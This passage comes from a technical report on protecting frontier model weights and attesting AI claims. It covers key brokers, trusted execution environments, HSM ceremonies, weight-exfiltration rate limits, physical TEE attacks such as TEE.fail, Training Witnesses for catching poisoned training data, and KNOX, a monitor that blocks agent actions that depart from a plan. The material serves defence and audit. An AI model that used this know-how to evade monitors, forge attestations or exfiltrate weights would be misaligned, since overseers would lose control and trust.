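Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that holds the wrapping key. The most convenient is the cloud provider's key management service, which may already be able to check the provider's TEEs. Its weakness is that an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, look up which key protects them, edit the policy to give themselves access, and ask the service to decrypt. The attacker doesn't need to forge an attestation or access a TEE.

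The second place is a machine that the developer owns, perhaps outside that cloud. An intruder in the cloud account then can't edit the policy, but the developer has to build a secure key service, check attestations correctly and protect a connection that now crosses the internet. An intruder could still edit the policy by stealing the account of whoever administers the developer's machine, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that this option eliminates the risk of policy edits seems too strong.

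The third place is inside the TEE that runs the model. The key is generated there and never leaves, as RAND's SL4 and SL5 benchmarks call for. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, though, so the service has to stay running and keep the key in encrypted memory. If a power cut wipes that memory and there is no other protected copy, the weights can't be recovered. A developer could keep a second copy encrypted under a root key from a ceremony, but then the TEE would no longer be the only way to access the weights.

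Signed policies would help in the first two places, provided that nobody can swap the broker for one that ignores signatures. One solution is to run the broker in a TEE too, and have the HSM give it access to the wrapping key only if its measurement matches the approved value. Somebody has to approve that measurement and set up the HSM. A ceremony is practical for this because the broker's software might change only a few times a year.

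For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This works for a model that a small team tests once a week, but a service that receives a request every five minutes would hardly ever be offline. In either case, the developer should log every release, and a daily limit like the one in the example policy can help it notice problems early.

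### Splitting the broker

Another way to restrain the broker's administrator is to use several brokers, none of which can release the key alone. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a different kind of key. In EigenAI, an operator runs a model and publishes an encrypted log of each request and answer. If someone disputes an answer, a group of verifiers reruns the request inside TEEs, which requires the private key that decrypts the log.

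A t-of-n scheme such as Shamir's divides that key among a set of servers. A verifier's TEE sends its attestation to the servers, and each server independently checks that the attestation is genuine, recent and from approved software. The servers then send their shares to the TEE over encrypted channels. The TEE rebuilds the key in memory, opens the log, reruns the request and erases the key.

The same procedure could release a weight key. With three servers, each run by a different administrator, and a threshold of two shares, editing one server's policy yields only one share, too few to recover the key. As with Sigstore's keyholders, a single bad update could reach all the servers, so they need different software or at least staggered updates.

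Splitting the broker does not protect against a broken TEE, because if one server accepts a false attestation, the others will too. As with any Shamir scheme, whoever combines the shares also gets the whole key. EigenAI's verifiers rebuild a private key that can open other logs from the same period as well as the disputed one. A developer that split a wrapping key this way would give each server in its fleet the means to open every file protected by that key. Threshold decryption avoids this because the TEE obtains only the data key it requested.

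### A separate key for each part of the file

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common format for model weights that stores a readable header followed by the raw numbers, grouped into blocks called tensors. It encrypts each tensor with its own data key, then encrypts, or wraps, all the data keys with one master key. The header holds the wrapped keys, the release policy and a signature over the whole header, so the broker can detect any change to the policy.

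Encrypting all 707 tensors of a 32-billion-parameter model adds only 178 kilobytes to the file, but it makes loading much slower. Loading took 95 seconds instead of 1.6 with PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and 95 seconds instead of 41 with the numerical library NumPy. Most of the slowdown comes from the prototype copying data in memory. Decryption accounted for only about 14% of the loading time for one 300-megabyte tensor, so a better implementation could presumably avoid much of the slowdown.

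Separate keys let a program decrypt only the tensors it uses. They add limited security, because the broker sends the loader the master key, which opens all 707. In the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the broker keeps the wrapping key. Combining the two designs would be more useful. A large model is spread over many machines, and a broker that unwrapped individual data keys could give each machine only the keys for its own part. A thief who broke into one machine would then get only a fraction of the model.

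CryptoTensors also doesn't require a TEE. Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy and that the adversary has the file but not the keys. A customer who legitimately receives the master key on an ordinary computer can copy it, regardless of the policy in the header.

One proposal for saving time is to encrypt only the sensitive tensors. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, encrypting a random 10% of the tensors slowed saving the file by only about 5%. But the test measured time and memory, not how hard it would be to retrain the encrypted tenth. A company that has changed a few tensors of a freely available model loses little by leaving the rest readable. For an unpublished frontier model, partial encryption would expose most of the weights the keys are supposed to protect.

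### Storage, enclaves and transport in the 2026 standards

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes giving each accelerator that handles protected weights a secure element, a dedicated component that stores the decryption and attestation keys where the host computer can't reach them. The weights would reach the accelerator still encrypted, so the host's processor would never handle them in readable form, unlike in step 6 above. Accelerators on the market don't fully support this. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code.

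Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a larger network that itself has no outside connections. The draft sets several rules for these enclaves:

- Each enclave stays within one physical facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.
- Only tested and signed code runs there, and engineers can't write and run code interactively.
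- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted physical media, with "appropriate physical safeguards".

A broker for such an enclave would also have to be inside the isolated network, which rules out a public cloud's key service. Ordinary traffic between sites, outside the enclaves, would pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

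When weights move on physical media, a courier carries the whole model, so this method needs a courier just as the root-key ceremonies do. If the HSMs at both sites already hold the same root key, as in the script for a hypothetical developer, the drive can carry the encrypted weights and their wrapped data key without the root key. A thief who copies the drive then can't read the weights unless the root key leaks. Shipments should also be rare enough for custodians to approve each one by name. The exception is training a single model at several sites, for which Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging drives every day. They acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under these rules.

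RAND published two reports on the same problem in August 2026. Its SL3 framework adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft also uses. These controls address 31 highly feasible ways of stealing weights, and RAND expects that developers can phase them in within six to twelve months.

The other report concerns secure inference data centres, buildings designed to meet SL5 for running finished models. RAND proposes dividing each centre into strictly separate parts and using data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Designers would check the protocols between the parts using formal methods, or mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. RAND argues that organisations could build such centres today with proven technology, whereas the SL5 task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and is waiting for better accelerators.

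Much of the disagreement is probably about scope. RAND's centres only run models, with fixed software and limited connections, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The SL5 draft also has to cover training and research, where the code changes constantly. Fixed software would also simplify key release, because the custodians could approve one set of measurements and rarely revisit it.

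### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company might release the keys to its model weights. Anthropic called it a sketch of early research but was already working on an implementation. In this design, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small loader on a separate virtual machine. A keyserver, Anthropic's name for the key broker, releases the decryption key after checking that machine's measurement. Most of the other software that serves the model stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it freely.

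Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not well established. For the time being, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for the physical security of the data centres and for the software that separates virtual machines. The post says the decision about which environments to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver". It doesn't say who can change the keyserver's rules, who holds the keys above it, or whether anyone witnessed the creation of those keys. Anthropic was also exploring independent keyservers run by other parties, which could provide some of the protection of a split broker.

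The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. Conveniently, new programs don't change the loader's measurement. But someone who can misuse the build server's signing key might get a weight-leaking program past the keyserver with every measurement correct, so that key deserves about as much protection as the release policy.

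These measures don't protect copies of the weights that were never encrypted. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the unencrypted weights left over from training once the encrypted version is ready, because the unencrypted copy would be an easier target.

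### Theft from a running system

The weights are unencrypted inside a working accelerator, even if key custody is perfect. An attacker who finds a flaw in the approved software, or gets harmful code approved, can read the weights there without requesting a key, but must still get them out of the building.

The rules for Weight Enclaves address both steps. Signed code and the ban on interactive programming make it harder to run anything that reads the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these rules aren't enough if the code consists of many small operations, because a compromised host could combine approved operations to leak data. They suggest having the firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that developers have verified as a whole.

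The limit on outgoing data is the fallback if all of this fails. Sending a model of S bits over a link capped at B bits per second takes at least S/B seconds, however clever the attacker is. For a model of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits:

| Outbound cap per enclave | Text that fits (tokens per second) | Time to send 2 TB | With a compressed copy and ten enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 310 million | 27 minutes | 40 seconds |
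| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 million | 1.9 days | 67 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 31,000 | 185 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 3,100 | 5.1 years | 46 days |

The second column assumes four bytes of text per token. The last column assumes that the attacker first reduces the weights to a quarter of their original precision, which often damages a model only slightly, and then sends a different tenth from each of ten enclaves running the same model. A developer therefore has to set the cap for all its enclaves together, based on the smallest copy still worth stealing.

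A cap of 1 Mbit/s is ample for a research team but far too low for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it must send out, and they haven't settled on specific limits. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or summarising results inside it. They also want developers to monitor the traffic for hidden data. Somebody will notice an attacker who uses the whole cap, because that leaves no room for the real answers. An attacker who uses only 1% of it to avoid notice needs a hundred times as long to extract the weights.

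A cap on outgoing data does not protect the data key, because the key is only 256 bits and takes less than three milliseconds to send even at 100 kbit/s. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reason that encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, since nobody can read them without the key. An attacker who copies the file from there and then gets the key out of the enclave has stolen the weights despite the cap. A developer that relies on a cap should keep the encrypted file behind it as well, or use accelerators that never reveal the data key to the software they run.

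## Keys that sign claims about training and deployment

A key broker releases a data key based on a signed statement about a machine. Regulators, customers and researchers may also want to rely on signed statements, for instance that a company is serving the model it submitted for testing, or that it kept certain data out of training. How much they can learn from such a statement depends on which key signed it and what the key's holder could know.

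### Three claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | Where the signing key is | What a valid signature leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| This chip is genuine | With the manufacturer, which signs a certificate for the chip's key | Where the chip is, whether anyone has tampered with it, and what it is running |
| This software is running on it | Inside the chip | Whether the software is safe, and what has changed since the measurement |
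| The developer trained or deployed the model as stated | With the developer, or inside a program that the developer runs | Whether the statement is true |

A developer might sign a statement that it trained a model without medical records. The signature would be valid even if the developer lied or an engineer forgot about a dataset that contained them. A ceremony for the signing key makes it harder for outsiders to forge such statements, but it doesn't stop the developer from signing false ones.

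Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the same weakness in the logs that an AI agent's software signs. If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the software still has its key and can keep signing well-formed records. Sokolov proposes tying each record to the state of the machine. The machine measures the model when it loads, and the hardware then signs that measurement together with a hash of the record and a fresh random number from whoever is checking.

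Sokolov tried this on a software emulation of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The checker accepted a correct record, flagged a changed model measurement, and rejected an old attestation and a false record attached to a genuine attestation. The test used a made-up hash in place of a real model file, so it shows that the protocol's logic works but not that real hardware would enforce it. Sokolov also points out that some deployments don't measure the model. An attestation that covers only the operating system would look the same whichever model the company had loaded.

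A genuine chip running the right software may not be where the verifier thinks it is, because an attacker can pass the verifier's questions to a genuine machine in another building and relay the answers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the attestation of a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole virtual computer, with one from the TPM of the computer it runs on. The verifier can then confirm that both come from the same physical machine. This requires trusting the cloud provider to issue the TPM certificates honestly, but doesn't require trusting it to keep the machine's data confidential.

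### From the manufacturer's root key to a signed claim

On an Intel processor, the chain from the manufacturer's root key to a statement about an AI system looks like this:

```
Intel's root key
  → certificate for the processor's certification key
    → signed report on an attestation key
      → quote: software measurement + hash of a session public key
        → claim signed with the session key
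```

1. Intel signs and distributes a certificate for each processor's certification key. That key is specific to the processor and to the version of its security-critical firmware.
2. A small Intel program in an isolated part of the processor uses the certification key to sign a report stating that the attestation key was created on genuine hardware.
3. The developer's program generates a session key pair in a TEE. The attestation key signs a quote, Intel's name for an attestation, which ties the session public key to the program's measurement, as with the loader's transport key in the previous section.
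4. The program signs its claims with the session private key, which never has to leave the TEE.

A verifier follows the same steps from the top. The session key saves time because a program can sign thousands of claims without requesting a new hardware quote for each one. Nobody has to protect the key for years either, because the program can generate a new one whenever it restarts. But the program controls what the key signs, so a verifier can trust the claims only as far as they trust the code.

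The damage from a stolen key grows towards the top of the chain:

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge |
|---|---|
| Session key | Claims that seem to come from one running program |
| Attestation key | Quotes for any software, apparently on one particular processor |
| Processor's certification key | New attestation keys for that processor |
| Manufacturer's root key | Certificates for processors that don't exist |

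One stolen attestation key can be enough for a large fraud. If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief with the key from one processor can make every machine in a data centre appear to be that processor. This is harder to do if the verifier keeps a list of the specific processors it expects and checks whether any of them appears to be in several places at once.

Verifiers also need current information about which keys and firmware versions to reject. Intel says the revocation lists and other data for checking its quotes expire after 30 days, so a verifier has to refresh them at least that often. In an isolated network like the Weight Enclaves of the previous section, somebody would have to carry the updates in.

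### Where the device key comes from

Every certificate for a chip depends on a secret that the chip acquired in the factory. The factory can generate the secret outside the chip and write it in, or the chip can generate the secret itself and send out only the public key.

If the factory injected the secret, a copy existed outside the chip at least briefly. The manufacturer, the contractor who runs the production line, an employee with access to the key server, or an intruder could have kept that copy. A careful manufacturer generates these secrets in an HSM and deletes them after delivery, but a customer can't confirm the deletion. A database of injected keys would also be an attractive target, because one theft could compromise millions of chips.

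If the chip generates its own secret, no copy should exist elsewhere. The customer still has to trust the chip's random number generator and firmware, as with an HSM. The factory also has to verify that the public key it certifies came from the chip. Otherwise, an employee could submit the public half of a key made on a laptop and receive a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.

Generating keys on the chip therefore makes it much harder to copy the keys of existing chips, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from certifying fake ones. Signatures look the same either way, so verifiers can't tell whether a manufacturer generated its keys on the chip and have to rely on factory audits. A factory can't hold a witnessed ceremony for every chip, but it can hold one for the root key and let auditors test the production process.

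### How Apple admits a server

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It went into use in 2024 and is probably the best-documented deployed system of this kind. Its main purpose is to protect users' data from Apple and from intruders, not to protect the weights, but its keys do the same work as in the chain above. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a server gets its certificate:

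1. At the factory, staff inventory the server's components and take high-resolution images of them. They then seal the server and activate its tamper switch.
2. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
3. Apple issues a certificate for keys that derive their security from a unique secret in the server's Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's chips that handles keys.
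4. A user's device checks this certificate before it sends anything. It also compares the server's signed measurements with a public, append-only log of approved software, and encrypts the request only to servers that match.

Images taken before sealing can help detect an attack that no signature can reveal. If someone adds a tiny component that monitors the memory, every attestation is still correct because the chip is genuine and its software is unchanged. Comparing the hardware with the factory images might reveal the extra component.

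Apple calls the issuing of certificates a ceremony, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the process for the year ending 30 April 2026. According to the resulting SOC 3 report, a short audit report on a service provider's controls, each ceremony requires a quorum of people from three separate Apple teams. Apple keeps the signing keys in offline HSMs.

A single ceremony may cover thousands of servers, too many for people to examine one by one. Participants in IANA's ceremonies can read out every serial number, but those in Apple's rely on a software toolkit, after first confirming that it is an approved version. The toolkit retrieves each server's software measurements and compares them with the public log. A server gets a certificate only if it passes all five of the toolkit's checks. An auditor can run a single check on one server, or have the toolkit print the web addresses it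 consults and then repeat the check by hand. A developer that has to certify many machines could copy this feature, because it lets a few people test an automated ceremony without having to trust the software.

The toolkit also helps confirm that the HSMs have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. This may be the most important control, because someone who obtained a certificate for a key on an ordinary computer could sign whatever measurements a user's device expects, and then read every request that reached that computer. The images and tamper switches would not prevent this, because no real server would be involved.

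Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance, the auditors' term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The firm didn't test physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers (Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC), and gave no opinion on the AI service itself. Only Apple, members of its security research programme and its enterprise customers may rely on the report.

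All three teams in the quorum work for Apple. Requiring all three makes it harder for a few employees to certify a fake server, but it offers little protection if Apple decides to certify one or a government orders it to. In those cases, users depend on the outside observer and on researchers who study the software.

Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a device may send data to software that nobody outside Apple has examined. The log still prevents Apple from quietly replacing that image later. Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers have to work out much of the rest from the finished program.

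### Whose keys matter on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, where Apple runs models it developed using technology behind Google's Gemini. These servers don't contain Apple's chips, so Apple can't attest to their hardware with its own keys alone. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators and Google's Titan security chip.

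| | Apple's own servers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches for the chips | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Records which machines belong | Apple's certificate authority | An append-only ledger that Apple maintains |
| Guards the buildings | Apple and its data-centre companies | Google |

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists two measures against a dishonest or compromised supplier. The ledger covers every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, so a key stolen from another Intel processor shouldn't be enough to join the fleet. Software attestation for any component that could leak user data must also depend on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

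InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the verification chain. That seems right for attestations of those companies' components. A thief with Intel's root key could forge an Intel quote but not another vendor's signature.

A second signature doesn't protect data if one vendor's hardware leaks it. If a flaw in Intel's memory isolation let an attacker read the TEE, for example, both attestations would still be true. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It also requires the host's firmware and operating system to appear in the public record, and keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

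The ledger can show that nobody has deleted or altered an entry, but someone still had to establish that the entry described a real, unmodified machine. Apple has the factory images and an annual audit for its own servers. Its announcement doesn't mention imaging Google's servers, and the audited year ended before the extension began. Apple also said that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

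### Signing the model file

A simpler kind of signature covers the model files themselves. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA uses a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Because a model may consist of hundreds of files, the signer hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate.

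If the signature check succeeds, the files are the ones NVIDIA signed. This detects tampering on a download site, but a model that an attacker corrupted before NVIDIA signed it will still pass. The signature also doesn't show how NVIDIA trained the model. NVIDIA suggests that compliance teams can use signatures to prove the integrity of every model in use. Signatures alone can't prove that, because a company can verify one model on disk and then serve another, unless the hardware measures what the server loads.

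NVIDIA signs with a private key that somebody has to guard. The OpenSSF format also allows signers to do without a permanent key, using Sigstore, the signing service whose root ceremony appears earlier:

1. An engineer logs in to an ordinary account, such as a work email account, and the engineer's computer generates a new key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and expires within minutes.
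3. The engineer signs the model. Sigstore's public log records the signature, and the computer deletes the private key.
4. Later, a verifier checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the log entry dates from those few minutes.

| | Short-lived key tied to an account | Long-lived key under ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| A thief needs | The engineer's account or computer | Access to the HSM and a quorum, or a flaw in the software that submits requests |
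| After a theft | Reject signatures from the affected period | Doubt every signature without independent proof of its date |
| Verifiers also trust | The account provider, and Sigstore's authority and log | Whoever gave them the public key |
| Works in an isolated network | Not for signing with the public service | Yes |

Short-lived keys still depend on ceremonies, because the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log are trustworthy only if its root keyholders have done their job. But one ceremony can serve thousands of engineers. The public log can be a drawback for a secretive developer, since an entry may reveal that somebody has signed a new model the company hasn't yet announced.

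Account-based signing is probably better for a developer with many teams releasing models to the public. A key controlled through ceremonies makes more sense for a few consequential signatures, such as those on a key broker's release policy.

### Training Witnesses

A file signature does not verify claims about how a model was trained. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a way to check which data went into a model without retraining it. Liu and Sharma developed the method so that machine-learning researchers could trust one another's results.

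Training consists of many small updates. In each one, the computer takes a batch of data and adjusts the weights. It also keeps a record called the optimiser state, which influences later adjustments. Liu and Sharma's software runs beside the training program and writes a certificate:

1. Before an update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
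3. It computes a random-looking number from these records. The number decides whether to check the update, which happens 1% of the time.
4. For a check, it repeats the update from the same starting point with the declared program and compares the results.

The trainer must commit to the result before learning whether it will be checked. A trainer who cheats can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss it, because the verifier issues a new random number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

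If each update has a 1% chance of being checked and every check catches undeclared text, a trainer who slips such text into k updates has a 0.99^k chance of escaping detection. That is about 37% for 100 updates and 0.7% for 500, but 99% for a single update, and one large batch can hold a lot of text. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoned data, but their experiments spread the attacks evenly over the training run. A trainer who concentrated the cheating in fewer updates would be more likely to escape, and a verifier worried about this would have to run more checks.

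Fingerprinting billions of weights with an ordinary hash at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed random vectors and hashes the results. For example, if a row has three weights and the only vector is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), raising the first weight by 1 raises the result by 2/3, which changes the fingerprint. Someone cheating could hide this by also lowering the second weight by 2, but couldn't hide a change to just one weight. With more vectors, a hidden change has to involve more weights.

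The mathematical guarantee against such hidden changes is weak, so in practice the protection rests more on experiments than on the proof. If the fingerprints and the optimiser state match, a check compares only one randomly chosen weight. If 1,000 of a model's 2 billion weights were altered, that comparison would find one of them once in 2 million checks. Liu and Sharma tried to evade the fingerprint of a 100-million-parameter model by optimising against it, and the fingerprint detected every attempt.

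At a 1% checking rate, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two GPUs, and nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low for a frontier model. Still, the method adds far less overhead than proving every step cryptographically, which took one earlier system up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

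The certificate relies on a hierarchy of signing keys. A permanent root key signs the first record, which contains the first session public key. Each later record has its own single-use key, which the software derives by hashing the previous key. Someone who steals the current key can't work backwards to forge earlier records, but can forge all later ones.

These keys are useful only if the trainer can't obtain them, and in the practical version the software that uses them runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma hide the keys with white-box cryptography, which is meant to scramble a program so that its owner can't extract or alter the secrets inside. They treat its security as an engineering assumption. They tested it by giving an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a certificate. The agent failed, but this is weak evidence because a dishonest trainer could spend months and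 use stronger tools. If every copy of the software contains the same root key, anyone who extracts it could forge a certificate for any training run.

Liu and Sharma also describe a slower alternative, in which the software proves its calculations cryptographically instead of hiding them. The software could also run in a TEE, using the chip manufacturer's chain of keys described above, in which case the trainer would have to defeat the hardware.

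Even an unforgeable certificate covers only one run from a known starting point. It can't show that the declared data was lawful or safe, or that the developer didn't train a second model elsewhere. Searches for particular text use exact matching, so they would miss a paraphrased test question.

### KNOX

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) does use a TEE, but to sign evidence of what an AI agent did during a test rather than how it was trained. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled environments in which the EU's AI Act lets companies test systems under supervision before selling them. The regulator can check the agent's behaviour without seeing the weights.

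Before the agent starts, a planning model reads the user's request and lists the exact actions the task should require. A second model carries out the task. A monitor compares each action with the list, blocks anything that doesn't match, and records the decision in a hash chain, where each entry contains a hash of the one before.

KNOX generates its signing key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) at startup, and an Intel quote certifies that key. One quote also covers the final hash in the hash chain, so a verifier can detect any missing or altered entry. The company running the test never holds the key, and the verifier has to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation keys instead. KNOX's threat model excludes physical attacks on the chips.

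A hardware quote took about 4 milliseconds and a signature with the session key about 0.1 milliseconds. The evidence added less than 1% to the models' running time. This excludes the overhead of running models in a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

Duddu and colleagues tested three small agents with simulated versions of services such as Gmail. The monitor compares hashes to detect actions that depart from the plan, and it blocked all of them. KNOX uses another language model for the harder task of deciding whether an agent has broken a privacy law. That model caught every prohibited disclosure by two of the agents and 82% of those by the third. KNOX signs its mistaken verdicts as well as its correct ones, and the signatures are equally valid.

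The hardware evidence also has a gap. The Intel quote covers the software the machine started with, but KNOX sets up restrictions on the operating system afterwards, for each request, so the quote alone can't show that they were switched on. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the restrictions to the measurements that the processor updates while it runs.

They can't repair the judge in the same way, because nobody can measure whether a legal opinion is correct. But the signed record contains a hash of the judge's weights, so a regulator with the same model can test it on cases with known answers and estimate how many of the signed verdicts are wrong.

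## What the hardware must be trusted for

KNOX's signed records and Apple's server certificates both depend on keys that should exist in only one chip. The custodians of a weight key assume the same about their HSM. Nobody at a ceremony can see inside a chip, so the key's owner also relies on five assumptions about the hardware.

| Premise | Part of a ceremony that tests it | What that part cannot reach |
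|---|---|---|
| Keys are random | None directly; witnesses can add dice rolls if the HSM accepts them | Whether the HSM used the rolls, and whether it turns random numbers into keys properly |
| Keys stay inside the device | A trial export, which the HSM must refuse | A hidden export command, or a leak through timing or power use |
| The device does what its screen says | Quorum tests, and a decryption repeated on a second HSM | Anything else the device does while giving the right answer |
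| Nobody made a copy at the factory | Wiping the device and generating a new key on site | Keys that were in the device on delivery |
| Tampering leaves a trace | Comparing seals and serial numbers with the last record | Changes made before the first sealing |

If an HSM generates its key during the ceremony, the factory can't have a copy, but a TEE's attestation key depends on a secret from the factory. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the manufacturer knows either the key or the secret behind it, and no ceremony at the user's site can test how well the manufacturer guards it.

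*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, lists other assumptions its users make: that the silicon has no backdoor, that the firmware has no exploitable flaw, that AMD runs its certificate service honestly, and that whoever houses the machine won't attack it physically. In a public cloud, the machine is usually housed by the cloud provider, whose software the TEE is meant to keep out.

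### What a FIPS certificate covers

Buyers of HSMs often look for validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory examines the device, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificate. The laboratory checks that the ciphers produce the correct outputs for known inputs, and reviews the source of randomness and the rules for entering, exporting and erasing keys.

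It also tests the physical protection against one of four levels. At Level 2 and above, opening the device must leave visible evidence. At Level 3 and above, opening a cover must make the device erase its keys. A Level 4 device must detect intrusion from any direction.

A certificate is useful evidence about a device's design, but weaker evidence about the unit a customer receives. The laboratory tested what the manufacturer sent, and someone in the supply chain could have altered the customer's unit. The certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions, so an owner may have to choose between installing an urgent fix and keeping a validated device until the new version is validated. It also doesn't cover the laptop that sends requests to the HSM, or the owner's choice of quorum.

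### ROCA: a perfect ceremony and a weak key

In October 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University announced a flaw called ROCA in security chips made by Infineon. The chips had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard, and under Common Criteria, an international scheme. Manufacturers had built them into laptops, hardware tokens and identity cards, including about 750,000 in Estonia.

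The flaw affected keys for RSA, a public-key method. An RSA private key consists of two large primes, and the public key contains their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from that product. Infineon's software saved time by building each prime around a power of 65,537, which ruled out most of the primes it could have chosen.

A small example shows the effect. When an ordinary large prime is the dividend and 210 the divisor, there are 48 possible remainders. A prime from an affected chip can leave only 12 of them:

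```
1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169, 173
```

The same restriction applied to much larger divisors. For a 2,048-bit key, the divisor was the product of the first 126 primes. The team estimated that finding the private key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time, whereas breaking a properly generated key of that size was far from feasible.

If an organisation had used such a chip in a ceremony like the one scripted earlier, the key would have been weak even though everyone did their job. The seals and serial numbers would have matched, the quorum tests would have passed, and the key would have worked after restoration from a backup. A comparison with a second device of the same model would have shown no discrepancy, and better witnesses would not have helped.

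Once the team had published the pattern, anyone could test a public key for it, because the product of two such primes leaves one of the same few remainders. ROCA didn't affect symmetric keys, but a comparable flaw in a symmetric root key for weights could stay hidden much longer, since outsiders would have no public key to test.

### The 2025 attacks on TEEs

In September and October 2025, two research teams published three physical attacks on TEEs. The attacks affected Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines.

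| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel processor's certification key; on AMD, a program's signing key |

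The table combines several accounts, including *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), The Hacker News (2025) for the systems that Battering RAM affects, and TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) for that attack's cost. An earlier research setup for attacks on memory reportedly cost around $170,000, so the lower price is a large part of what is new.

All three attacks require physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025) to about 15 minutes. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff could give an attacker physical access, and that the attack leaves no trace.

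TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key of an Intel processor that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key they could certify their own attestation keys and sign statements about software that was not running in any TEE. They also passed a check of NVIDIA's confidential computing by presenting a genuine attestation from an accelerator in a different computer. They did not extract a key in NVIDIA's case, although Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers.

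Both processor makers replied that such attacks were outside what their products promise to stop. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and did not change its position. For Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional memory-integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against that type of attack, not as a remedy for all three.

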